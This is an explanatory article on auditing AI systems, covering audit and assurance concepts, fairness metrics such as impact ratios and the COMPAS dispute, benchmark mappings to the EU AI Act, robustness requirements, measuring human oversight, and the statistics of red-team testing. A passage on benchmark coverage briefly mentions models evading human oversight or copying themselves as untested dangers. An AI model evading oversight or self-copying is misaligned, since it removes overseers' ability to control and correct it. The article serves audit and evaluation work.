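# Auditing AI systems with metrics and tracking their compliance

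## What is an audit of an AI system?

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic comparison of the system, or of the organisation behind it, with stated requirements. An auditor collects evidence, judges whether the requirements are met, and reports a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Auditing comes from older fields, mainly company accounting. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit in general as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and weighing it objectively "to determine the extent to which the audit criteria are fulfilled", a definition reprinted in the EU railway agency's glossary entry *Audit*.

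Most AI audits concern learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written by a programmer. Some are narrow decision tools, such as software that ranks job applicants, and others are general-purpose models like the ones behind chatbots. Pressure to audit these systems grew after outsiders found faults in some already in use. In a well-known case from 2016, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that the US justice system used to predict reoffending, and reported systematic bias against defendants of colour (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

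### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that scores job applications, and an employer interviews the applicants who score above a pass mark.

An *evaluation* measures what the tool does. A tester might run it on 1,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have already sorted, and find that it agrees with them on 870. Its accuracy on those applications is 87%, but this doesn't show whether the tool is acceptable, because nobody has yet decided what accuracy would be good enough or whether agreeing with recruiters is the right goal.

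*Verification* determines whether a particular claim is true. If the vendor states that the tool never receives applicants' names, a verifier can inspect the tool's input data to confirm or refute this.

An *audit* needs a requirement and someone accountable for the judgement. Suppose an employer's policy is that its screening tool must pass applicants from every group at no less than 80% of the highest group's rate. A named auditor with no stake in the tool checks last year's records and finds that it passed 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. Dividing the women's rate of 30% by the men's rate of 40% gives an impact ratio of 0.75, so the auditor reports that the tool does not meet the policy, even if its accuracy is 87%.

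*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, uses similar meanings to these. It groups evaluation and verification as "assessment" and keeps "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party.

*Assurance* is the justified confidence that an audit gives to people who did not carry it out. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. It requires three parties: a responsible party (here, the employer), a practitioner who examines the evidence, and intended users who will act on the conclusion, such as a regulator or the applicants. The practitioner cannot be either of the other two, and the responsible party cannot be the only user.

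### The parts of an audit

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure for AI that they call the criterion audit. It is an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. They developed the procedure partly by auditing hiring tools under a New York City law. Its steps follow roughly the same order as those in ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which cover organisations of every kind.

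The auditor first sets the scope of the audit, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the tool works and decide which version, jobs and months to cover. The scope can decide the result. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring system that lists candidates over several screens, which makes recruiters much more likely to contact those on the first. An audit of the scores alone would miss a bias that arises from how candidates are displayed.

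The criteria are the requirements the auditor checks, and each must be specific enough for evidence to show whether it has been met. Lam and colleagues wrote fourteen for hiring tools. Eight concern the statistics. For example, the auditee (the company or agency under audit) must describe its data, define what counts as a positive outcome and disclose the impact ratios. Three require that a person or body is responsible for bias and has done the work, and the last three require a proper assessment of the risks. The city's law required only the statistics. Lam and colleagues added the rest because they thought an auditor could not vouch for the figures without knowing how the organisation controls the risk of bias and sets its priorities.

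An auditor can gather evidence in two ways. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In indirect verification, the auditee runs them and the auditor checks the results, perhaps by reading message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues built their procedure on indirect verification. It is quicker where an internal team already tests the system, and they argue that auditors who run the tests themselves are not independent enough to judge how good those tests were. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. This possible weakness of indirect verification is serious for learned systems, because whoever runs the tests usually picks the test data too.

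The result of comparing the evidence with a criterion depends on choices the auditee has already made. For example, an employer could calculate selection rates from the applicants it interviews or from those it hires, and the two may give different ratios. The auditor has to judge whether the choice was reasonable before accepting the number. The comparison yields a finding on each criterion, and the findings together support an overall conclusion.

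The report contains those findings, the outcome, the auditor's formal opinion, the scope, and a statement on independence. Lam and colleagues would let the auditee read it before publication, but only to point out factual errors and material omissions.

The audited organization is responsible for fixing any problems, and might retrain the tool, change the pass mark or stop using the tool. ISO's guidelines end with a follow-up, while Lam and colleagues' procedure ends with a certificate of the result. The law or contract under which the audit is done determines whether failing it has any consequence.

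### Who does the auditing, and what they audit

ISO sorts audits by who carries them out. In a first-party, or internal, audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or other interested party examines the organisation, as when an employer audits its software vendor. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines the organisation, either for certification or because a law requires the audit.

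Internal auditors know the system and can catch faults before release. But organisations rarely show the results to anyone else, and Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard such audits as credible or independent. Lam and colleagues class even audits by outside contractors as internal unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. The rule for audits of US public companies is stricter. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1000* (2024) requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance", and they fail if a reasonable investor who knew the facts would doubt their impartiality. If an external audit takes place only after release, however, harm can spread before anybody finds the fault.

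An audit may cover a model, a whole system or an organisation. In the hiring example, the model is the trained component that turns an application into a score. The system also includes the pass mark, the recruiters and the screens they look at. The organisation is the people and procedures that decide when to test, change or withdraw the tool. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on the context that evaluation reports should supply, makes a similar distinction between model, application and governance audits, and treats an evaluation as the test run within a model audit.

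Measurement so far has concentrated on models. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which 57.3% of the measures proposed for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. The paper compares this with aerospace, where certifiers use system-level tests to look for system-level faults. Even those checks can fail, as they did before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The manufacturer had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors.

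Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading developers to examine the whole company, because a model can do harm without reaching the public, for instance if someone steals it or the company misjudges its internal use. A narrower audit may be enough for a hiring tool, covering the system and a few questions about who is in charge.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

An audit's conclusion is never certain. Accountants distinguish two degrees of confidence, which the IAASB defines by the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when the audited information is materially misstated, meaning wrong enough to matter to its users.

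For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion that the company has complied with the law in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* describes the form of this conclusion as negative. The auditor writes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has failed to comply.

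To give reasonable assurance about the screening tool, an auditor might recompute the impact ratios from the original applications, test whether the records are complete, and check the controls that stop staff from changing the pass mark unnoticed. To give limited assurance, the auditor might ask staff how they calculated the ratios, compare this quarter's totals with last quarter's, and look into any large jump.

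The IAASB holds that the level of assurance, whether limited or reasonable, cannot ordinarily be quantified. Limited assurance covers a wide range. It must at least raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and at most it falls just short of reasonable assurance. Readers therefore need to know what the auditor did, and the standard calls for a fuller summary of the work when assurance is limited. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors examine samples, rely on judgement and work with evidence that is often persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance takes less work, but criteria unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other.

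An auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to say so. Accountants call this a disclaimer of opinion. They can otherwise give an unqualified opinion (the accounts are fair), a qualified opinion (fair except for a stated matter) or an adverse opinion (not fair). Lam and colleagues point out that AI auditing has no settled equivalent of these categories, so even a plain "pass" can be hard to interpret.

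### Why learned systems are harder to audit than accounts

Accounting rules specify how a company must record a sale or a debt, but nobody wrote rules for which applicants the screening tool should pass. Its criteria were set during training and are stored as a large number of numerical weights, which people cannot read as rules. Documentation is often sparse as well. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to treat documenting training data as slow and optional, and that auditors have no standard tools or metrics.

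Results also vary by chance. The ratio of 0.75 came from 1,000 applicants, and another 1,000 would give a somewhat different figure. General-purpose models add further variation because they can produce different outputs from the same input. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists this as one of the limits on repeating a developer's tests, and adds that small changes in a prompt's wording can shift results surprisingly far.

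An audit's conclusions also depend on where the system is used. A tool that treats groups alike among applicants for warehouse work may not do so among nurses, whose applications look different, and a score for the model alone will not show this. The system also changes as vendors update the model and the software around it, and users change their habits, so a correct conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks", as Brundage and colleagues put it.

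Some of this is a difference of degree. Financial auditors sample too, and the IAASB suggests warning readers that a past evaluation of a company's controls does not hold for future periods. The missing specification seems to be the deeper problem. More data can narrow a statistical estimate, and a repeat audit can deal with change, but an auditor cannot reach a verdict until someone has decided what the system should do. The employer's 80% policy specifies this for only one property.

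### A disputed word

The main objection to current AI auditing is that people use "audit" for anything from a questionnaire to months of testing, so an employer who hears that a tool has "passed an audit" learns very little. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, finds that people often use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), evaluation and assurance interchangeably. Researchers have not settled what an audit should involve either. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits that cover more than the model, and 65.5% proposed an approach without applying an existing one. They also found large gaps between this work and what traditional audits require, such as independent external auditors and a traceable process that follows a standard.

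Lam and colleagues define an audit narrowly. What they call a criterion audit must use standardised, public criteria and be aimed at compliance with a law or standard. Its auditors need training and accreditation, and at least part of the result must be public. This definition excludes ProPublica's work on COMPAS, because the journalists had no formal access to the system. It also excludes risk assessments, which end in a list of risks rather than a pass or a fail. The definition makes it possible to check whether something counts as an audit, though few audits could satisfy it while accreditation is so new. Lam and colleagues disclose that they work for BABL AI, which sells these audits and so has an interest in the definition, but they also warn that little stops a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

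*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats audits as one part of "assurance". It defines an audit as an examination of a system's outcomes that mostly happens after release and tends to be punitive. Assurance is broader and more constructive, covering both outcomes and the whole process of building the system. Brundage and colleagues almost reverse the two terms, using "audit" for the examination of both systems and company practices, and "assurance" for what the audit delivers. The Frontier Model Forum avoids the term "audit" for its own category, "third-party assessments", which excludes broader auditing and checks of regulatory compliance.

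Bogen puts less weight on definitions and places each exercise on two scales, the breadth of its question and the independence of the assessor. This is more useful than another definition, but it leaves out the amount of evidence behind the answer. An independent firm can investigate the same narrow question with a one-page vendor form or three months of testing, and both exercises would sit at the same point on Bogen's scales. Accountants' two degrees of assurance reflect that difference, as do the graded assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI.

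## How does a rule become a number that can be checked?

If an employer's policy requires every group's pass rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, much of the auditor's preparation is already done. Laws are seldom this specific. They forbid discrimination or require "appropriate" accuracy, so someone has to decide what to measure.

Turning a rule into a number that can be checked takes four decisions. The first is which property of the system the rule concerns, for instance that applicants from different groups have similar chances. The second is which *metric* to use, meaning a number computed from the system's behaviour or records that stands in for the property. The third is which test population to compute it on, and the fourth is the *tolerance*, the value beyond which the auditor reports a violation. The auditor needs all four to reach a verdict, and changing any of them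 can reverse it.

### One set of decisions, several verdicts

Suppose the screening tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in group A and 10 of 50 in group B. The auditor interprets the obligation not to discriminate as requiring similar chances of selection for both groups, and again uses the impact ratio as the metric. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so group B's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67.

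US recruiters commonly set the tolerance using the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests unfair selection. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) attributes this rule of thumb to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The tool's ratio of 0.67 fails this test, although with only 150 applicants some of the gap could be due to chance.

An auditor could instead compare rejection rates. The tool rejected 70% of group A and 80% of group B, and 70/80 is 0.875. With the same 0.8 tolerance, the tool would now pass, even though its decisions haven't changed.

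The test population matters just as much. Suppose the 150 people applied for two kinds of job. For warehouse work, the tool selected 28 of 80 applicants from group A and 7 of 20 from group B, which is 35% of each. For office work, it selected 2 of 20 from group A and 3 of 30 from group B, which is 10% of each. The impact ratio is 1.0 for each job, but 0.67 when the jobs are pooled, because a larger share of group B applied for office work, where the selection rate was lower. The pooled figure doesn't show that the tool scores the groups differently, but it may still point to a problem, for example if the employer's adverts steer group B towards office work.

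Local Law 144, the New York City law that Lam and colleagues worked with, requires an independent auditor to compute impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it leaves much else open. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that a company may use data from any place and any period. Some published figures made them suspect that the applicants were not from New York. They both work for Eticas, a company that sells such audits.

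The law also lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, on the grounds that statistics for such small groups are unreliable. In the city's 2020 census figures, women of two or more races were 1.83% of the population and men of two or more races were 1.57%, so an auditor could exclude both groups when auditing a typical applicant pool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the exemption removed because it can hide the groups most exposed to bias. Their objection is fair, but a ratio based on six applicants would still be uninformative without the exemption. An auditor could publish the counts for small groups without drawing a conclusion from them.

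Filippi and colleagues note that the law sets no tolerance either. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and still meet its duty to be audited.

### When the tool gives scores

Many hiring tools give each applicant a score and leave the pass mark to the employer, so there may be no selection rate to compute. The city's first draft rules required auditors to compare the groups' average scores. The revised rules required them to compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, as if the employer always selected the top half.

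Filippi and colleagues, who work for the company Holistic AI, argue that both metrics can understate bias. In one of their examples, two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average of 50 but different spreads. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, half of each group scores above 50, and both of the city's metrics equal a perfect 1. But an employer with a pass mark of 64 would select about 16% of the group with the wider spread and 1% of the other, an impact ratio of about 0.06.

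They then examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a pass mark of 50 out of 100. Checking each model for gender and for ethnicity gave 20 cases. In four of them, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the actual pass mark fell on different sides of 0.8 for some group, and in three of those, the median metric missed a disparity that the real decisions showed. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the pass mark.

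The flaw is real, but these data come from one company and don't show how often it would matter elsewhere. In one of the three missed cases, the ratio moved only from 0.800 to 0.786. Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements: the average impact ratio over all possible pass marks, and the share of pass marks at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the candidates of two or more ethnicities, the first gives 0.83 and the second 0.65, so with a tolerance of 0.8 for both, the group passes the first test and fails the second. Where the employer's pass mark is known, it is better to test at that mark, as Filippi and colleagues also recommend.

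A badly built metric can also exaggerate bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had language models make hiring, lending and medical triage decisions about made-up profiles that were identical except for names suggesting six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the gap between two repeated runs, which they treated as noise. They interpreted the result, about 2.4, as substantial disparity.

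The apparent disparity came almost entirely from how the metric is calculated. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers are. For normally distributed noise, the gap is about 2.25 times as large, so a model with no disparity would score about 2.25 on this metric. Using a corrected method on 7,909 decisions by four models, Morla and colleagues found only a small effect in some of the hiring tests. In those tests, names suggesting white men scored lowest.

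### The COMPAS dispute

Auditors can calculate the impact ratio from a record of decisions alone. If they also know what happened afterwards, they can compare a tool's mistakes across groups, though reasonable metrics for doing so can give conflicting results.

ProPublica's case against COMPAS was that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had wrongly rated a larger share of Black defendants as high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that defendants with the same risk score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the case to show how two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions. In the paper's example, an auditing tool supports both sides' claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

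A little algebra shows why both sides could be right. Suppose a tool either flags a person as high risk or does not. Four quantities describe how it performs on a group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

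ProPublica compared false positive rates. Equal PPV is the yes-or-no counterpart of the calibration that Northpointe defended. The four quantities are tied together:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The formula comes from counting flags in a group of *N* people. The tool correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N* of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

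Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in two groups of 1,400 people each. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 700 people reoffend and the tool flags 420 of them. Since 70% of its flags are correct, it flags 600 people in all, including 180 of the 700 who do not reoffend, so its false positive rate is about 26%. In the second group the base rate is 20%, so 280 people reoffend and the tool flags 168 of them. It flags 240 people in all, including 72 of the 1,120 who do not reoffend, so its false positive rate is about 6%.

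In both groups, 70% of the people the tool flags go on to reoffend (a PPV of 0.7), and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders. But someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Better engineering cannot make all three measures equal across the groups unless the base rates become equal or the tool makes no false flags. The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 6% while keeping the PPV at 0.7, but the tool would then catch only 15% of that group's reoffenders.

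The false positive rate matters to defendants who would not have reoffended, while a judge wants a flag to indicate the same risk whichever group a defendant belongs to. The same arithmetic applies to hiring whenever groups differ in the share of applicants who meet the employer's standard. An auditor can report all of these numbers, but whoever writes the criterion has to decide which of them must be equal across groups.

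### From the EU AI Act to benchmarks

A general-purpose model makes many kinds of decisions, so an auditor cannot assess it by counting just one kind. Testers instead use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In 2024, *COMPL-AI Framework*, by Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, made the first full attempt to connect the European Union's AI Act to benchmarks. It started from six ethical principles in the Act, derived technical requirements from the Act's articles, and matched benchmarks to as many requirements as possible. Some of these benchmarks closely follow the legal text, while others are only distant substitutes for what it requires.

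| Duty in the Act | What COMPL-AI measures |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Share of 74 yes/no questions, some deliberately misleading, in which the model denies being human |
| Be robust to errors and faults | Among other tests, the change in score on a knowledge test after testers add spelling errors or paraphrase the questions |
| Let users interpret the output | How well the model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right |
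| Provide information that helps explain the output | Nothing, for lack of adequate tools |
| Allow appropriate human control | Nothing, because the duty falls on the system and its users |

The first row is a fair translation. In the third, a model's confidence estimates could be perfectly accurate and users could still have no idea why it gave an answer. Guldimann and colleagues concede that this measure misses parts of interpretability. They tested only the model, not the software around it, and they warn that their suite is not official software for auditing compliance. When they ran it on 12 prominent models of the time, smaller models did poorly on robustness, and nearly all the models had trouble with fairness and diversity. They also found some of the benchmarks, including those for privacy, too simple to support firm conclusions.

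Later projects have built on or widened this work. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into smaller ones and matches each to a check. Some checks are technical tests, and others examine how the organisation works.

*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) turns COMPL-AI into a dashboard that the bank BNP Paribas uses to review language models before deployment. The dashboard scores the 12 of COMPL-AI's 18 requirements that have benchmarks. It sorts the scores into bands with boundaries at 0.40 and 0.70, which Quériaux and colleagues describe as policy choices that do not come from the Act. It also shows a weighted average, in which resistance to cyberattack counts for 35%, toxicity for 25%, and privacy and robustness for 20% each. A model that scores 0.3 on cyberattacks and 0.9 on the other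 three would average 0.69, just under the upper boundary, but with equal weights it would average 0.75. Staff at the bank can change the weights, so an auditor would need to know which weights produced a given average. The software records them with each run.

Scores can easily become hard to trace to the tests behind them, as the bank's earlier practice shows. When a reviewer asked why a model had scored only 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, staff had to search a 209-line log for the ten responses that had produced the score.

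Benchmarks also leave whole duties untested. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They first checked the model's judgement against questions labelled by people. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state false things as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. This is unsurprising, because the six benchmarks mostly cover knowledge, reasoning and social bias. Other tests may cover evading oversight and self-copying, but a company could report high scores on all six benchmarks and offer no evidence about the dangers that worry regulators most.

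### Does the benchmark measure the property?

A score can mislead even if no developer tunes a model to the test, because the test may measure the wrong property. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a metric measures the property it is said to measure. For instance, a mathematics test written in difficult English has poor construct validity for pupils still learning English.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of the problem. The reviewers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, then used keywords, automatic screening and hand checks to select the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts answered the same 21 questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made for it.

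Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only questions from data that was easy to obtain. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

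Bean and colleagues give the example of a school examination that forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those questions is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers, where language models struggle. The review's recommendations include defining the property precisely, testing its parts separately and sampling questions to represent the whole task. They also advise checking how far unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, affect the score.

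This review assessed how researchers described their benchmarks, so a poorly documented benchmark might still work well. The reviewers also often disagreed. On the 46 articles that two people coded, their agreement after allowing for chance was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same property, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other. For safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests, the rankings often had little relation to each other. The format also affected the rankings, since benchmarks on which another language model graded the answers tended to produce similar rankings even when they were meant to measure different things.

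The most awkward result for auditors is that, across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. A typical BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. An auditor who used it as the metric for non-discrimination could conclude that a model is fairer when it only reasons better.

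Two safety tests may both be good and still agree only weakly, since "bias" may cover several distinct properties and general ability may influence many scores at once. If so, a criterion that only requires a model to pass "a bias benchmark" is too vague to audit, because the choice of benchmark could decide the result.

### Requirements for robustness audits

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness, which is roughly the ability to keep working acceptably when inputs or conditions change. Nobody can test this until someone specifies which changes the system must handle and how much worse it may perform. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) set out what a method for auditing robustness should include. They screened 2,890 publications and drew 43 requirements from the 74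 they kept. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and added a 44th after two respondents said that audits should also cover models, data and services bought from other companies.

The requirements start from an explicit claim, which should identify the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the acceptable result. For the screening tool, a claim might be that rewording an application without changing its content moves the score by no more than 5 points out of 100 in at least 95% of cases. An auditor could test that by rewording a sample of applications. Passing would not show how the tool handles scanned applications with missing pages, because a system that withstands one kind of change may fail under another.

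Several of the other requirements deal with the choices that can alter a verdict:

- Auditors should use standard metrics where these exist, and report the test conditions and acceptance rule with every result.
- They should list the conditions they have excluded, and limit the conclusion to what they tested.
- They should check whether a gain in robustness has made something else worse, such as accuracy or fairness.
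- Test data should cover the relevant groups and rare cases in sufficient numbers.
- Tolerances should suit the field in which the system is used.

Several practitioners noted that the first and last of these are in tension, since a common metric with a common tolerance makes audits comparable but may suit neither a hospital nor an employer. Their comments suggest a compromise in which terms, metrics and reporting are standardised, but auditors choose their own tools and tests and justify the choice.

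Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were favourable, and every requirement had at least 71% support. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because it is hard to disagree with a statement such as "data should be checked for errors", and only 42 of the 128 respondents had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. More than half of all respondents were aged 18 to 24, and about 8% of the people invited replied. Owotogbe and colleagues say that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. The requirements are most useful as a checklist of what to decide before testing. They do not set tolerances, so an auditor who follows all 44 still has to find out, or ask a regulator, how large a fall in performance is too large.

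### Duties without a metric

Adequate human oversight is the usual example of a duty that seems impossible to measure. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that the Act's principle on oversight "does not impose any technical requirements on the base models". That is true of a model tested alone, because an auditor cannot tell from the screening tool's scores whether a recruiter reads them critically. Their conclusion leaves open whether an auditor could measure oversight in the whole system.

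The share of the tool's recommendations that recruiters overrule can't show on its own whether their oversight works. If they overrule 1%, the tool may be very good, or the recruiters may be approving almost everything without looking. A better test would be for the auditor to slip 50 applications with deliberately wrong scores into the recruiters' normal work and count how many they correct. If they correct only 5, oversight is failing.

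If they catch 45, oversight may still be inadequate. The recruiters may have had more time than usual that week. They may have the authority to correct a single score but not to stop a tool that is going wrong, or they may fear trouble if they disagree with it too often. The sceptics are right that no single metric can show that oversight is adequate, but parts of it can be measured, and a bad enough result on one part can justify a failing verdict.

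For the rest, auditors break the duty into questions that documents, interviews and observation can answer. For example, under the human participation requirement in Owotogbe and colleagues' list, the auditor establishes when a person must review a result, and whether that person may correct it, reject it, approve continued use or stop the system. The auditor also distinguishes people who only watch from those who can intervene and those who have the final say. One practitioner in the survey warned of "rubber-stamping", so auditors have reason to check records of past interventions as well as the written policy.

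The bank's dashboard has six unscored requirements. Named reviewers judge two of them, explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome), using a rubric, a written description of what each grade requires. For three others, someone completes a declaration. A declaration is only the auditee's word, whereas a second reviewer can apply the same rubric and dispute the grade. A rubric for oversight, for example, might give no points if nobody is responsible for stopping the tool, one if a named person is, and two if records show that this person has the necessary access and has used it.

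Replacing a form with a measurement is not always an improvement, as with the sixth requirement, environmental impact. COMPL-AI asks developers to report the resources they used in training. Quériaux and colleagues instead measure the electricity a model consumes while the dashboard tests it. Their figure is more reliable than a developer's statement, but it covers only the test run. The energy used in training may be far larger, and auditors still need the form to learn about it.

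## How much evidence does a verdict need?

An auditor who has settled on a metric and a tolerance can still reach the wrong verdict if there is too little data. The screening tool that selected 30 of 100 applicants in group A and 10 of 50 in group B had an impact ratio of 0.67, below the usual tolerance of 0.8. If it had selected two more people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the tool would have passed.

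Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the employer's policy covers only last year's decisions and the auditor has every record, the ratio was 0.67 and there is nothing to estimate. Usually, though, people want to know how the tool treats applicants in general, including those who will apply next year. The 150 applicants are then only a sample, so chance affects the result.

### The uncertainty in an impact ratio

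An auditor can express this uncertainty as a 95% *confidence interval*, a range calculated with a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. A ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so statisticians usually work with its logarithm and convert back at the end. When a tool selects *x* of *n* people, the variance of the logarithm of the selection rate is roughly 1/*x* − 1/*n*. The variances for the two groups add up:

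(1/10 − 1/50) + (1/30 − 1/100) = 0.103

The square root of this, 0.321, is the standard error. The natural logarithm of 0.667 is −0.405, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it, from −1.036 to 0.225. Converting back gives an impact ratio between 0.36 and 1.25.

The data are therefore compatible with a tool that selects group B at about a third of group A's rate and with one that favours group B, so they support neither a pass nor a fail. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives an interval for the ratio itself rather than its logarithm. On these counts it runs from about 0.25 to 1.09, which is also inconclusive. If the selection rates stayed at 30% and 20%, the auditor would need about 1,800 applicants, twelve times as many, for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

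An audit can show that a tool selects two groups at different rates without showing that the difference exceeds the tolerance. In the earlier example of 500 men and 500 women, the ratio was 0.75, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.89. The interval excludes 1, so the tool probably selects women at a lower rate than men. But it also includes 0.8, so the tool's long-run ratio may still be within the tolerance.

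The four-fifths rule does not account for sampling error. Morla and colleagues note that this makes it usable in enforcement but also likely to flag small samples. If a tool selected 30% of each group in the long run, then in samples of 100 applicants from one group and 50 from the other, one group's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 40% of the time.

US federal rules on employee selection, as reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), say that if the numbers are "too small to be reliable", agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of decisions by a hiring vendor's algorithms, counts adverse impact only if the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8 and the difference between them is statistically significant.

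Lam and colleagues require error bars on impact ratios in their criteria for hiring tools. To test significance, they also prescribe a z-test for samples of 30 or more and, for smaller ones, Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on a large-sample approximation. For the 150 applicants, the z-test gives a p-value of 0.19, so if the tool really selected both groups at the same rate, a gap at least this large would appear in about 19% of samples.

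### When the test finds no failures

Some requirements concern failures that should almost never happen, such as a chatbot giving instructions for making a weapon. An auditor may run thousands of tests and see no failures.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)^3000. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3 divided by the number of trials. To bound the rate at 1 in a million, an auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

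*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests, has 520. The table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate would produce no failures.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
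| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. If the question is whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, which makes it stronger evidence than a single failure would be. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate and should hardly change anyone's mind.

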